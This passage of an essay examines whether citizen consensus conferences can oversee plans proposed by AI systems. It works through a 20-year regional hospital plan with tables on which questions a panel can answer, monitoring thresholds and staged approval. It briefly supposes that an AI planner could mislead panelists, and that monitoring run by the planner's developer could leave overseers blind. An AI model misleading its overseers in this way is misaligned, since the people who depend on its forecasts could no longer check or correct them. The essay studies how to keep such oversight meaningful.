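A consensus conference takes months to prepare, but an AI system could answer every objection with a new 4,000-page version by the next morning. The panel would then be judging a plan that its witnesses had not read. Organisers could prevent this by freezing the text before the first preparatory weekend and treating any major revision as a new proposal.

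If AI greatly speeds up research, many hard-to-reverse decisions could arrive within a few months of one another. Panels could not consider them all, even with better summaries, because panelists have limited time. Panels would therefore have time to deliberate on an AI's plan only if a government or another body can delay it. A region choosing between hospital designs could probably wait, but a country that fears a rival may refuse to.

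### A consensus conference on 20 years of health care

Conditions and monitoring carry over best, provided that harm appears while people can still undo it.

The health authority of a region with two million people and twelve hospitals asks an AI system for a plan to reduce avoidable deaths without spending more. The system proposes to close five hospitals over 20 years, treat all strokes at one centre, have software decide which patients see a doctor first, and train fewer surgeons because machines will do more of the work. It forecasts 400 fewer deaths a year by the end of that period. Three other AI systems support the plan. Human specialists can follow most of the plan but cannot reproduce the forecast.

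The authority convenes 15 residents. At the preparatory weekends they write their questions and choose witnesses, including an ambulance driver, a nurse, a stroke specialist, a health economist, the system's developer and patients from remote villages. One panelist asks what goal the authority gave the system. The goal was to reduce deaths, so the system gave no weight to care that makes people with dementia more comfortable. The panel can notice this without understanding the system, and it can ask for a new plan with a wider goal.

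The table sorts the panel's questions by how well it could answer them.

| Question | How well | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether each stage goes ahead? | Well | Panelists can compare a minister, an elected council and the developer |
| Who can leave the scheme? | Well | They can ask whether patients may see a doctor directly, and at what cost |
| What do monitors measure, and who publishes it? | Well, with help from statisticians | Deaths, waiting times and journeys are easy to understand |
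| How much longer may villagers travel so that more people survive? | Well | This is a choice between values, once someone has estimated both amounts |
| Will 400 fewer people die each year? | Badly | No witness can reproduce the forecast, and the AI critics may share its errors |
| Will staff work as the plan assumes? | Badly | Nurses and drivers can judge the first stage, but not hospitals 15 years from now |
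| Could a better plan exist that no system proposed? | Hardly at all | The panel sees only the plans on the table |
| Will hundreds of changes together cause a harm that nobody has named? | Not at all | Neither the panel nor its experts would know where to look |

When the panel sets conditions on a plan, it should take into account which questions it answers badly. It can start by asking, for each part of the plan, when any harm would become noticeable and what it would take to reverse that part.

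| Part of the plan | When harm would show | What going back would take | Sensible condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stroke centre | Within about two years | Reopening wards | Keep the old wards and staff until the results are in |
| Software that sorts patients | Months for missed emergencies, years for missed cancers | Enough clinicians who can still do the job | Clinicians recheck a random sample |
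| Five hospital closures | Several years | New buildings and new staff | Lease the sites, with no sale for ten years |
| Fewer trainee surgeons | Ten years or more | Another decade of training | Leave this out until the machines have done the work |

Even the easiest part takes time to check. Suppose the stroke centre treats 1,000 patients a year, and 15% of stroke patients died within a month under the old system. The monitors raise an alarm if the number of deaths is so high that an unchanged rate would reach it no more than 5% of the time. If the real rate rises to 17%, they have about a one in three chance of noticing after six months and about a four in five chance after two years. By then about 40 more patients would have died. A panel could reasonably accept that risk if doctors had good evidence for stroke centres, but it should know the risk before agreeing to "careful monitoring".

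The panel might therefore approve the stroke centre for two years, refuse the cut in training, and ask to meet again before any hospital closes. This matches Drexler's small steps and davidad's wish to limit how long a policy can run. It also resembles the conditional verdicts on GM crops, except that the panel would ask to judge the next stage itself.

Small steps have two drawbacks. Each one can look acceptable while the region gradually loses the staff it would need to undo the changes, so a returning panel should ask what it would now take to reverse the plan. A good plan may also produce little benefit until most of it is in place. If the stroke centre works well only after the ambulance service has changed, a panel that judges the first stage alone may stop something worthwhile.

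### Two conclusions from the same history

Panels have long judged technologies that their members could not fully understand, which gives some hope that they can judge plans proposed by AI. The Norwegian panel of 1996 could say that the country had enough good food without mastering genetics. Panelists on the hospital plan could likewise insist that patients keep access to a doctor and that somebody outside the health authority count the deaths. These demands would make sense even if the plan came from a system far more capable than any doctor.

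A sceptical reading is that earlier panels judged unfamiliar technologies by relying on human institutions they could assess. For example, it can help to know who paid for a study. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A panelist therefore knows to discount a company's favourable result. An AI planner, unlike a human expert, has no career to lose if it misleads her. She can ask who trained it and who will profit from it, but the answers don't tell her which mistakes it makes.

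The hopeful conclusion is reasonable for the rules about who decides and who can leave, which people would write and enforce. The doubtful one is reasonable for the forecast and any part of the plan that only AI systems can check. The hopeful conclusion weakens if AI also takes over the surrounding institutions. Good measures chosen by a panel protect nobody if software from the planner's developer also records the deaths, analyses them and advises the minister whether to stop. Some of the monitoring should therefore rely on things people can count for themselves.

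Researchers could test part of this without waiting for a superhuman planner. They could give several panels a technical plan with planted errors, limit the panels to witnesses who understand only some of it, and give half of the panels AI critics. If the panels with AI critics caught more of the errors without rejecting more of the sound parts, that would be some direct evidence for the hopeful conclusion. The test would still not cover mistakes that the researchers could not recognise.
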